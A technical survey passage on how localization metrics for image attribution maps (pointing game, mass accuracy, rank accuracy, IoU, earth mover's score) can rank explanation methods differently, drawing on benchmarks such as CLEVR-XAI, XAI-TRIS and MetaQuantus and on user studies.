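*Playing the Network Backward* uses the generous rule for ties in the pointing game, which counts a hit if any of the tied top pixels lies in the mask. A blank map would therefore get a perfect score in the pointing game and 0 on mass accuracy. The rule also helps KernelSHAP, which hides groups of neighbouring pixels, estimates each group's effect on the output, and gives every pixel in a group the same value. With 80 groups in a 224 by 224 image, an average of 627 pixels share each value. KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score, 0.961. When the paper scored only one pixel drawn from the top group, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had scored 0.855 under the generous rule.

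Arras and colleagues left blank maps out of the average for Grad-CAM. This probably changed its scores little, because they are low anyway. If a tenth of its maps had been blank and had counted as 0, its rank accuracy would have been 0.15 instead of 0.17. But the same rule can give a high score to a method that nearly always fails. RISE scored 0.800 in the pointing game on edited photographs, based on only five maps. It would have scored 0.02 if the other 195 had counted as misses.

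*Playing the Network Backward* rejects any configuration of a method that returns a blank map for even one of the 50 validation images. This rule excluded 5 of the 40 configurations of one of the paper's own methods. It is strict, but it prevents a method from improving its average by returning blank maps on hard images.

Leaving out maps also means that methods' scores may be averaged over different images. Arras and colleagues drop questions for Integrated Gradients too, whenever the numerical error of the integral stays above 1 per cent. If the dropped questions are harder than average, both methods gain an advantage over those scored on every question. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many maps they left out for each method and by comparing all methods on the images where every method produced a usable map.

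## Does the choice of metric change which attribution method wins?

Each of our three small maps beats the other two on at least one metric.

| Metric | P | Q | R | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | P |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Q |
| MIN | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.29 | Q |
| Rank accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | R |
| ROC area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 | R |
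| Average precision | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1.00 | R |
| Earth mover's score | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | R |
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit | P and R |

We built these maps so that the metrics would rank them differently. A real benchmark averages scores over many images, so changing the metric changes the winner only if a method's maps tend to share a fault, such as spillover, that one metric penalizes more than another.

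Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. Number the n methods from best to worst on each metric, and let d be the difference between a method's two places. The correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose methods P, Q and R take places 1, 2 and 3 by mass accuracy, but 3, 2 and 1 by rank accuracy. If d is the difference between a method's two places, the sum of d² is 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. We calculate the correlations below from published averages, and tied methods share the mean of their places, which changes the formula slightly. The correlation is noisy when there are few methods. For two unrelated orderings of six methods, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.45.

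### CLEVR-XAI: agreement depends on the mask

The results tables of Arras and colleagues cover eleven methods, including the seven defined at the start. The other four are Guided Grad-CAM, Excitation Backprop (a form of LRP that follows only positive contributions), Gradient × Input (the gradient times the pixel's value) and Deconvnet (a relative of Guided Backprop that ignores which units were active for the image). The table shows how well mass accuracy and rank accuracy agree on the order of the eleven methods.

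| Questions | Mask | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, all | target object | 0.94 |
| Simple, answered with near certainty | target object | 0.97 |
| Simple, about colour | target object | 0.99 |
| Simple, target over 1,000 pixels | target object | 0.78 |
| Simple, all | all objects | 0.76 |
| Complex | Unique | 0.96 |
| Complex | Unique first-non-empty | 0.99 |
| Complex | Union | 0.93 |
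| Complex | all objects | 0.83 |

With the target mask on all simple questions, LRP comes first and Excitation Backprop second on both metrics, and the last four places are also the same. The rankings differ only in the middle, among methods that score almost equally. Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM and VarGrad all have a mass accuracy of 0.58, and SmoothGrad has 0.60, so a difference of 0.02 is enough to move a method several places.

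Two metrics can agree because they share a fault, so the agreement is weaker evidence that both measure explanation quality well than Arras and colleagues take it to be. For example, both metrics would give a low score to a correct map of a network that had used the wrong object.

With the all-objects mask, the two metrics agree on which three methods lead and disagree about much of the rest.

| Method | Place by mass | Mass accuracy | Place by rank | Rank accuracy |
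|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 2 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 4= | 0.73 | 4 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 4= | 0.73 | 8 | 0.34 |
| Guided Backprop | 6= | 0.72 | 5 | 0.48 |
| VarGrad | 6= | 0.72 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Gradient | 8 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input | 9 | 0.56 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 10 | 0.32 | 6 | 0.39 |
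| Deconvnet | 11 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.23 |

Grad-CAM rises from tenth to sixth, while VarGrad drops from joint sixth to tenth. VarGrad's drop is weak evidence against its maps, since a perfect map of the target alone would score only about 0.28 here, as we saw. Grad-CAM's broad cells cover more than the target, which helps it under this mask. Its rise also looks larger than it is, because five methods have similar rank accuracies, between 0.29 and 0.39.

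On big targets, the gradient's rank varies the most between metrics. It ranks fourth of the eleven methods by mean mass accuracy, second by median mass accuracy, behind only LRP, and tied for eighth with Grad-CAM by mean rank accuracy. The choice of metric could therefore make the gradient look like one of the better methods or one of the worse ones on the same images.

### Tuning each method to each score

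Arras and colleagues pooled the colour channels differently for mass accuracy and rank accuracy. They also tuned each method's other settings separately for each metric, choosing those that scored highest on the target mask. The chosen settings were the same for both metrics, except that some gradient methods did better with unsquared gradients on rank accuracy, and Grad-CAM used a different layer for each metric.

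The correlation of 0.94 therefore compares each method's best score on one metric with its best score on the other. The metrics might agree less if they scored the same map from each method. Arras and colleagues also kept the settings chosen for the target mask when they scored the all-objects mask, so the correlation of 0.76 partly reflects those settings.

The settings can matter more than the metric. Integrated Gradients is third by mass accuracy and joint third by rank accuracy on the target mask, but with a black baseline image instead of a grey one, it scores 0.27 and drops to ninth on both. SmoothGrad's inventors recommend more noise and fewer noisy copies than the tuned version uses. With settings in that range, it would lose at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and fall from fourth place to sixth or lower.

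The network answered about 39,000 simple questions correctly, so the standard error of a mean rank accuracy is around 0.001. Even a gap of 0.02 between methods would almost certainly reappear on new questions, but it is much less certain that the gap would remain with a different baseline or pooling rule.

### XAI-TRIS: an edge filter wins on two metrics out of three

Clark and colleagues scored sixteen attribution methods and four controls on three metrics: precision (rank accuracy on absolute values), mass accuracy and the earth mover's score. They published the results as box plots, without a table of averages, so we can compare winners but cannot calculate a rank correlation.

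Mass accuracy and the earth mover's score mostly agree. On the moved-and-rotated task with smoothed noise, both rank the Laplace edge filter first for the fully connected network and close to first for the convolutional one. No attribution method is best across all tasks on any of the three metrics.

How clearly a method wins sometimes depends on the metric. By mass accuracy, PatternAttribution is clearly the best in three cases with white noise: the linear task with logistic regression, and the linear and XOR tasks with the fully connected network. It doesn't stand out in the same way on the earth mover's score. PatternAttribution estimates which part of each unit's input carries signal, partly to ignore suppressors, so little of its mass should fall outside the mask. But it may spread that mass unevenly inside the mask, which would lower the earth mover's score without changing mass accuracy.

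Attribution methods generally do much better under precision, with most of them beating the controls in most combinations of task and network. The paper's main finding, that popular methods often fail to beat noise and edge filters, therefore depends mainly on the other two metrics.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The thin T covers 64 pixels near the middle of the image. One map has the value 1 on the whole T and 0.02 everywhere else. An edge filter marks 64 pixels equally, half just inside the T's outline and half just outside.

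| Map | Precision | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map with a faint background | 1.00 | 0.44 | about 0.86 |
| Edge filter | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.99 |

The faint background holds more than half of the correct map's total, and much of it has to move a long way to reach the T. It doesn't affect precision, because every background pixel ranks below the mask. On a smooth background, attribution methods probably leave low values across the image and edge filters probably don't. If so, the filters will do badly on precision and well on the other two metrics.

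### Grad-CAM and VarGrad on photographs

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods on 8 networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. It shows how much the metrics' rankings of the methods differ, but it can't show which ranking is right because the evidence is not planted. Six methods have both a pointing score and a mass accuracy: the gradient, Input × Gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location's gradient separately). The table gives the scores for two of them and the correlation between the metrics over all six.

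| Network | Pointing, Grad-CAM | Pointing, VarGrad | Mass, Grad-CAM | Mass, VarGrad | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
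| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect pointing scores correspond to mass accuracies of only 0.51 to 0.60. Part of the drop comes from the different chance levels, which are 0.59 for pointing at the box and 0.18 for mass inside the outline. Adjusted for chance, the pointing scores are still 1.00 and the mass accuracies fall to between 0.40 and 0.51.

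Some of the remaining difference comes from the mask. The outline fills only about 31 per cent of the average box, so a map spread evenly over the box would have a mass accuracy of roughly 0.31 on the outline. Separating the effect of the formula from that of the mask would require also scoring pointing on the outline and mass on the box.

VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks in the pointing game and, as *Does Explainability Transfer?* notes, on five by mass accuracy. Changing the metric turns one Grad-CAM win, on MobileViT-v2, into a tie. Averaged over the networks, Grad-CAM leads by 0.88 to 0.84 in pointing and trails by 0.49 to 0.50 in mass accuracy. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance was largely an artefact of pointing at boxes, but the comparison between these two methods doesn't support so strong a claim.

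Both metrics also show Grad-CAM failing on EfficientViT-B2. Its peak hits the box less often than a random point would, and its mass accuracy is not far above chance. The network's last feature map is unusually flat, which seems to make Grad-CAM peak sharply in the wrong place.

The ranking of SmoothGrad and VarGrad reverses more clearly. Of the eight networks, SmoothGrad has the higher pointing score on six, VarGrad on one, and they tie on one. By mass accuracy, VarGrad leads on seven, by up to 0.12, and ties on one. VarGrad computes a variance, which involves squaring. Squaring makes a map more peaked and, as we saw earlier, tends to raise mass accuracy. The benchmark's measure of concentration is consistent with this, ranging from 0.58 to 0.78 for VarGrad and from 0.27 to 0.41 for SmoothGrad.

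The two lowest correlations in the table have different causes. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ ranks last in the pointing game, at 0.49, but second in mass accuracy, at 0.44. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.87. Grad-CAM++ is unstable on this network and returned 12 constant maps in a rerun on 100 photographs. Common software counts such maps as misses in the pointing game but treats their mass accuracy as undefined. On MobileViT-v2, the low correlation comes largely from near-ties. Four methods have pointing scores between 0.88 and 0.92, and three of them have mass accuracies between 0.44 and 0.46.

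The choice of network changes the ranking of methods more than the choice of metric does. Across the six methods, the two metrics, pointing and mass, have an average correlation of 0.71 on a given network. Between networks, the average correlation is only 0.28 for pointing and 0.37 for mass. A paper that tests its methods with five metrics on a single network therefore does not measure the larger source of disagreement.

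### When IoU disagrees with everything else

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten methods related to Grad-CAM on 859 brain scans with outlined tumours and 1,401 photographs with boxed objects. Two of the ten are versions of their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, which keeps the gradient's main spatial pattern, which Grad-CAM averages away. The single-layer version uses only the last layer, and the multi-scale version adds a map from a finer layer. They report IoU at half the maximum, the pointing game, and lift, which is mass accuracy divided by the mask fraction.

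| Pair of metrics | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Lift and pointing game | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lift and IoU | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Pointing game and IoU | 0.96 | 0.14 |

On the brain scans, the multi-scale version ranks first on all three metrics. On the photographs, it ranks first in pointing, second in lift and eighth in IoU. Grad-CAM++ ranks first in IoU, with 42.8 per cent to the multi-scale version's 26.1, but only seventh in lift. These gaps are far too wide to be near-ties, so the choice of metric does change which method wins on the photographs.

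The difference comes from the size of the targets. Tumours cover about 3 per cent of a scan on average, while the boxes cover 44.4 per cent of a photograph. If the part of a map above the threshold lies wholly inside the box, IoU is the area of that part divided by the area of the box. A multi-scale map could therefore score 26 per cent by marking about a quarter of the box and nothing outside it. Diffuse maps keep more pixels when the threshold is half the maximum, so they fill more of the box.

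Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues make the same point and show that their method has the highest IoU for objects that cover less than a tenth of the photograph. However, their overall IoU ranking is no guide to the quality of the maps, because a completely even map would come first. Its IoU would equal the box's share of the photograph, which averages 44.4 per cent in their data, higher than any of the ten methods scored.

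### Near-ties and paired tests

We cannot tell from averages alone whether a small lead is reliable. On ResNet50 in the August 2026 benchmark, Grad-CAM has a pointing score of 0.98 and SmoothGrad 0.97. If we take the rounded scores as exact, Grad-CAM missed 20 of 1,000 photographs and SmoothGrad missed 30. Whether Grad-CAM's lead is reliable depends on which photographs each method missed.

- If SmoothGrad missed the same 20 and another 10, the methods differ on 10 photographs and Grad-CAM wins all of them. Two equally good methods would produce so one-sided a result about once in 500 trials.
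- If no photograph defeated both methods, they differ on 50 and Grad-CAM wins 30 to 20. Equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about once in five trials.

A paired test compares the two methods image by image. For scores that are not just hits and misses, a common choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the images by the size of the difference between the methods and tests whether one method's wins make up a larger share of the rank total than would be likely by chance. The matching effect size is the rank total of the wins minus that of the losses, divided by the total of all ranks, so it runs from −1 to 1.

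Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran such tests, and their results on the brain scans show why averages can mislead. The multi-scale version has a higher mean IoU than another method, LayerCAM (15.4 per cent against 14.7). But it has the higher IoU on only 44 per cent of the scans, and the difference between the methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.87).

The opposite happens on the photographs. The single-layer version has significantly higher lift in the paired test, with an effect size of 0.23, although the median lifts are nearly equal, at 1.72 for the single-layer version and 1.71 for the multi-scale one. The multi-scale version is significantly better in the pointing game, by 3.6 percentage points. The winner therefore depends on the metric, but the difference in lift is too small to matter much in practice.

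Claiming that two metrics disagree about a pair of methods requires significant results in opposite directions. If A is significantly better on one metric and the other shows no clear difference, the second metric may be noisier. SmoothGrad and VarGrad narrowly miss this standard if we treat each network as one trial and ignore ties. VarGrad's seven wins out of seven by mass are significant (p = 0.016), but SmoothGrad's six out of seven in pointing are not (p = 0.125). Tests on the individual photographs might show whether the metrics disagree for each network.

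*Does Explainability Transfer?* also uses networks as its unit of analysis. It ranks the eleven methods that work on every network and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. In the pointing game, two average ranks must be at least 5.34 apart to differ significantly. SmoothGrad ranks best, with an average of 2.94, but the test separates it only from the gradient and Input × Gradient. The test does not separate SmoothGrad from Grad-CAM, and it leaves most of the order in between unresolved. More photographs would not help much, because the test is about whether an ordering would hold on a new network, and there are only eight networks.

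Some of the scores may also come from too few photographs. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. With 1,000 photographs, about half the scores should end in an odd digit, so the pattern suggests that only 50 were used. If so, a difference of 0.02 amounts to a single photograph, and many of the methods' ranks on those three networks mean very little.

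### Ranking models instead of attribution methods

Some researchers use localization scores to compare models rather than attribution methods. They apply one attribution method to several models and prefer the model whose maps agree best with the masks. The ranking of the models can then depend on the attribution method.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compare six concept bottleneck models in *CBM-Bench*. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. To check whether each concept depends on the right part of the image, they compute a map for each concept and measure its mass accuracy, using positive values only, against a mask of the annotated part. They use three collections of photographs: CUB (birds), PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

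The paper's main results use Grad-CAM, but it also reports scores for Guided Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient. The table shows how well each pair of attribution methods agrees on the ranking of the six models.

| Photographs | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| PartImageNet | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
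| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM produce the most similar model rankings on all three datasets, as expected, because Guided Grad-CAM includes the Grad-CAM map as a factor. Input × Gradient often ranks the models quite differently. On CUB, the model MCBM ranks last under both Grad-CAM (0.260) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.525) but ties for first under Input × Gradient (0.293).

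Some of this reordering is again among nearly tied scores. On Pascal-Part, the six scores for Input × Gradient range only from 0.048 to 0.059. Each is an average over three training runs, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs, so the negative correlations there may be noise. The differences on CUB are larger. Another model, CEM, leads MCBM by 0.143 with Grad-CAM but trails it by 0.005 with Input × Gradient.

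A change of that size also affects other results. Alshami and colleagues combine mass accuracy with two other measures into a score for how risky it is to correct a model's concepts by hand. Mass accuracy has full weight in this sum, so switching from Grad-CAM to Input × Gradient would shift the gap between the CEM and MCBM scores on CUB by 0.148.

The attribution method affects their general conclusion too. They find that the models show limited spatial grounding with every attribution method, but with Guided Grad-CAM on CUB, all six models have more than half of their attribution mass inside the part masks.

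MCBM predicts the concepts on CUB with 72 per cent accuracy, while the other five models reach 95 or 96. This gives some independent reason to doubt its first place, since a model that predicts concepts poorly may also localize them poorly. But a model can find the right part of a bird and still misjudge its colour. We cannot determine from the scores whether Grad-CAM or Input × Gradient describes MCBM correctly, because nobody planted the evidence that these models use.

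## How can a localization metric itself be tested?

When two metrics disagree about which attribution method is better, computing more scores of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. Researchers have therefore tested the metrics themselves by damaging images and networks to see whether the scores fall, building cases in which the right map is known, and checking whether maps with better scores help people more.

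### Damaging the image or the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that we can't check a metric's accuracy without knowing the right explanation, but we can check its reliability. Their software, MetaQuantus, tests whether a metric's score stays steady after a disturbance too slight to change the network's predicted label, and whether it shifts after one strong enough to change the label.

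The input test adds random noise to the pixels. The model test multiplies the network's weights by random numbers centred on 1, which barely differ from 1 in the slight version and flip the sign of many weights in the strong one. After each disturbance, MetaQuantus recomputes the scores and applies two criteria:

- **Intra-consistency** compares the scores on the same images before and after, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The average p-value should be high after slight damage and low after strong damage.
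- **Inter-consistency** looks at individual images. After slight damage, it is the share of cases in which an attribution method keeps its rank among the methods. After strong damage, it is the share in which the new score is strictly lower than the original.

The table gives this last share for the pointing game and mass accuracy. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST is a similar set of clothing pictures.

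| Images | Box's share of the image | Pointing, input test | Mass, input test | Pointing, model test | Mass, model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | varies | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| MNIST | about 35% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 35% | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| MNIST digits on photographs | 25% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Hedström and colleagues suggest that large masks are the cause, since a scattered map can still score well if the mask covers much of the image. As evidence, they cite the images of digits on photographs, where the boxes are smaller and strong input noise lowers both scores more often. But those images also have a busier background and are used with a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mask size.

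Mask size can't explain the pointing game's results on the model test either. On the digits pasted onto photographs, at least 53 per cent of the original maps must have been hits, because a miss already has the lowest possible score. MetaQuantus averages the scores from five damaged runs before comparing them with the original, so a hit counts as lowered unless all five runs also hit. If the damage had scattered the peaks at random, all five would have landed in a box covering a quarter of the image only about once in a thousand times. Nearly every original hit should therefore have counted as lowered, but almost none did.

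The p-values suggest another explanation. On ImageNet, the average p-value for mass accuracy was 0.56 after slight damage to the network and 0.52 after strong damage. For the pointing game, the averages were 0.87 and 0.90. The other three datasets show the same pattern, so the strong damage seems to have changed the maps' scores hardly more than the slight damage did. The damaged networks may still have produced similar maps, or the software may not have passed the damage on to the attribution methods. Either way, the model test is weak evidence against the metrics.

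The criterion also treats the two metrics unequally. The pointing game passes only when a hit becomes a miss, so its pass rate can't exceed its original hit rate. Mass accuracy passes if it falls by any amount. If its scores moved up and down at random, it would pass half the time, so its 0.57 on ImageNet is only slightly above chance.

MetaQuantus averages the four numbers into an overall score, which is higher for mass accuracy on ImageNet (0.58 against 0.54) but higher for the pointing game on the other three datasets. Steadiness accounts for half of this score. As a check, Hedström and colleagues included a useless metric that always returned the same values, and it scored 0.50. On MNIST's model test, the pointing game got the same four numbers as this metric.

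In another experiment, on ImageNet with three kinds of network, rank accuracy and top-k intersection did best among four localization metrics, by narrow margins. Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric need not be valid. It is also uncertain whether a localization score should fall when the network is damaged. If the damaged network still responds to the object, a faithful map will still highlight it.

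### One changed weight

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used a model simple enough that the correct saliency map is known. Their sparse linear model multiplies each pixel of an MNIST digit by a weight, adds up the products to score each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Most weights are zero. Each product is the amount that pixel adds to the class score, so the products form a correct saliency map. On every image, the pixel with the highest product fell inside the box around the digit.

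They then changed the weight of the top left pixel in every class, so that this pixel had the highest product. All class scores rose by the same amount, which left the predictions unchanged and the accuracy at 79.51 per cent. The pointing game fell from 100 per cent to 0. (MNIST's background pixels are 0, and any weight times 0 is 0, so the pixel values must have been shifted at some stage. The paper doesn't explain this.)

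Suppose the scores for "7" and "1" are 9 and 6 without the corner, and the corner adds 20 to each. The corner then supplies 20 of the 29 points for "7", so a correct map of that score peaks there, and the pointing game rightly records a miss. But the corner has no effect on the choice between "7" and "1", because the 20 points cancel. A map of the *difference* between the two scores would be zero at the corner.

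So the example shows that a correct map can get a low score, and that a map of one class score can explain something different from a map of the decision. It doesn't show that the pointing game measured the map wrongly. Wang and Wang likewise attribute the mismatch to the model, not the explanation.

They also say that the argument extends easily to other metrics that compare maps with prior knowledge. The principle does extend, but the size of the drop depends on the metric. If 50 mask pixels have the value 1 and the corner pixel has 1.01, the pointing game is a miss, while rank accuracy and mass accuracy are both 0.98. A much larger corner value would lower mass accuracy a lot, but rank accuracy would stay at 0.98 because the corner pixel can take only one of the 50 places counted.

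A second experiment supports a similar point with a neural network. Wang and Wang made almost invisible changes to ImageNet photographs so that an untrained VGG-16 with random weights would label them correctly. It classified 99.96 per cent of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 72.23 per cent for a trained VGG-16 on the originals. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects much less precisely for the untrained network, but this is not evidence against Grad-CAM, because the network was responding to changes spread across the picture.

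### Simulated eye movements

Research on eye movements has had the same trouble with conflicting metrics. In that field, a saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture, and the ground truth is the set of points where their eyes came to rest, called fixations.

In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) tested metrics on simulated data, so they knew the true fixation density, which gives the probability that a fixation lands on each pixel. They made up a density and drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it. They then derived five maps from the same density and scored them with seven metrics, but no map was best on all seven.

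The reason is that the metrics reward different maps:

| Metric | What it measures | Best map |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | How often a fixated pixel outranks a random one | Any map that orders the pixels as the density does |
| Shuffled ROC area | The same, but against places where people looked in other pictures | The density divided by the usual density across pictures |
| Normalized scanpath saliency | The map's average value at fixations, after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1 | The density |
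| Information gain | The log-probability of the fixations, compared with a baseline | The density |
| Correlation; Kullback–Leibler divergence | Agreement with a blurred map of the fixations | The density, blurred in the same way |
| Similarity (the same formula as MIN) | Overlap with the blurred map | No formula; a search gives a slightly sparser map than the blurred density |

The same reasoning applies to planted masks. Let p_i be the probability that pixel i lies in the mask, given the information available to a method. If a non-negative map s sums to 1, its expected mass accuracy is the sum of s_i × p_i. This is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest one, and the best map puts its whole total on the most probable pixel. If the mask's pixel count K is known, the best map for MIN instead spreads the total evenly over the K most probable pixels. For the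 ROC area, ordering all the pixels by probability is enough.

For example, suppose the evidence is at place A with probability 0.6 and at place B with probability 0.4. A map that divides its total saliency between them in those proportions has an expected mass accuracy of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A map that marks only A has a higher expected score, 0.60, even though it doesn't show that the evidence could be at B. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that a method has less information.

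Kümmerer and colleagues propose that each model should predict a density, from which the benchmark derives a separate map for each metric. They tested this with six models on 1,003 pictures viewed by 15 people. The models' original maps gave inconsistent rankings, but with the derived maps, all seven metrics ranked the models in the same order. DeepGaze II, from the same research group, came first.

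The derived map is best only if the model's density is right. One older model, AIM, scored higher on normalized scanpath saliency with a blurred map than with its own density, because blurring improved a poor prediction.

This remedy is harder to justify for attribution methods. An Integrated Gradients map is supposed to show how much each pixel contributed, and it would no longer do so if it were reshaped to suit mass accuracy. Arras and colleagues partly applied the remedy by tuning each method separately for each metric.

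### Blanks and spillover

Another test is to damage a perfect map in a controlled way. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, 2016) did this with fixation maps for 300 pictures. They set a random 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the high-valued pixels to zero and measured how far each metric's score fell, as a percentage of the distance from its upper limit to chance.

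With 75 per cent of these pixels blank, the earth mover's distance had lost only 17 per cent of its lead over chance, compared with 60 per cent for the ROC area and 82 per cent for similarity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence had lost 391 per cent, which puts it far below chance, because it heavily penalizes zeros where people looked. The earth mover's distance changed so little partly because each blank pixel had bright pixels nearby.

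We can run a similar test on the scores for planted masks. For the table, we start with a perfect, even map on the average CLEVR-XAI mask and alter it in two ways. The first version blanks the map over a random three quarters of the mask. The second keeps the map over the whole mask and adds spillover just outside it. The spillover covers an area three quarters the size of the mask, and its values are 1 per cent lower than those inside.

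| Metric | Blanks | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Rank accuracy | about 0.26 | 1.00 |
| ROC area | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MIN | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Earth mover's score | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |

Only IoU and MIN clearly register both errors.

Bylinskii and colleagues found that when people looked at several places, the earth mover's distance can give a better score to a map that marks the middle and misses them all than to one that finds only some of them. Suppose the planted evidence consists of three small, equal parts at the corners of a triangle with sides of 40 pixels, in a 64 by 64 image. A map that marks one part has an earth mover's score of 0.70 and a mass accuracy of 1.00, while a map that marks the empty centre has a higher earth mover's score, 0.74,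 but a mass accuracy of 0.

### Do better-scoring maps help people?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. Others instead saw a map from a separate network that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier, or three similar training photographs with the same label.

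To test the metrics, Nguyen and colleagues took 150 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 150 from a dog-breed dataset. They correlated each map's localization score with how often people judged that photograph correctly. The masks were boxes drawn by people, so the evidence was not planted.

| Maps | IoU | Pointing game | Box overlap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
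| All other combinations | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, IoU accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these metrics are a poor guide to how useful a map is.

However, the data probably understate the relationship. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of help, so the accuracy measured for each photograph is very rough. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy reflected real differences between photographs, the true correlation would be about 0.44 instead of 0.22. This correction would barely change the correlations near zero.

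The maps also gave people little benefit for the metrics to predict. On ImageNet, including some deliberately manipulated photographs, people who saw only the label and confidence were right 72.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 72.6 per cent with Grad-CAM, 73.9 per cent with Extremal Perturbation and 72.1 per cent with the map that ignored the classifier, and the differences between these three kinds of map were not statistically significant. The similar photographs helped more, with an accuracy of 76.1 per cent.

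A more serious problem is that the correlations use only photographs the network classified correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". A map centred on the object could raise people's accuracy just by making them more willing to accept the label, which would lower their accuracy on photographs with a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this on manipulated dog photographs, where maps tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes.

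The study is therefore better evidence on whether well-placed maps help people check labels than on whether localization scores identify correct maps. If a network relies on the background, a correct map of it would score low but could still help someone find the fault.
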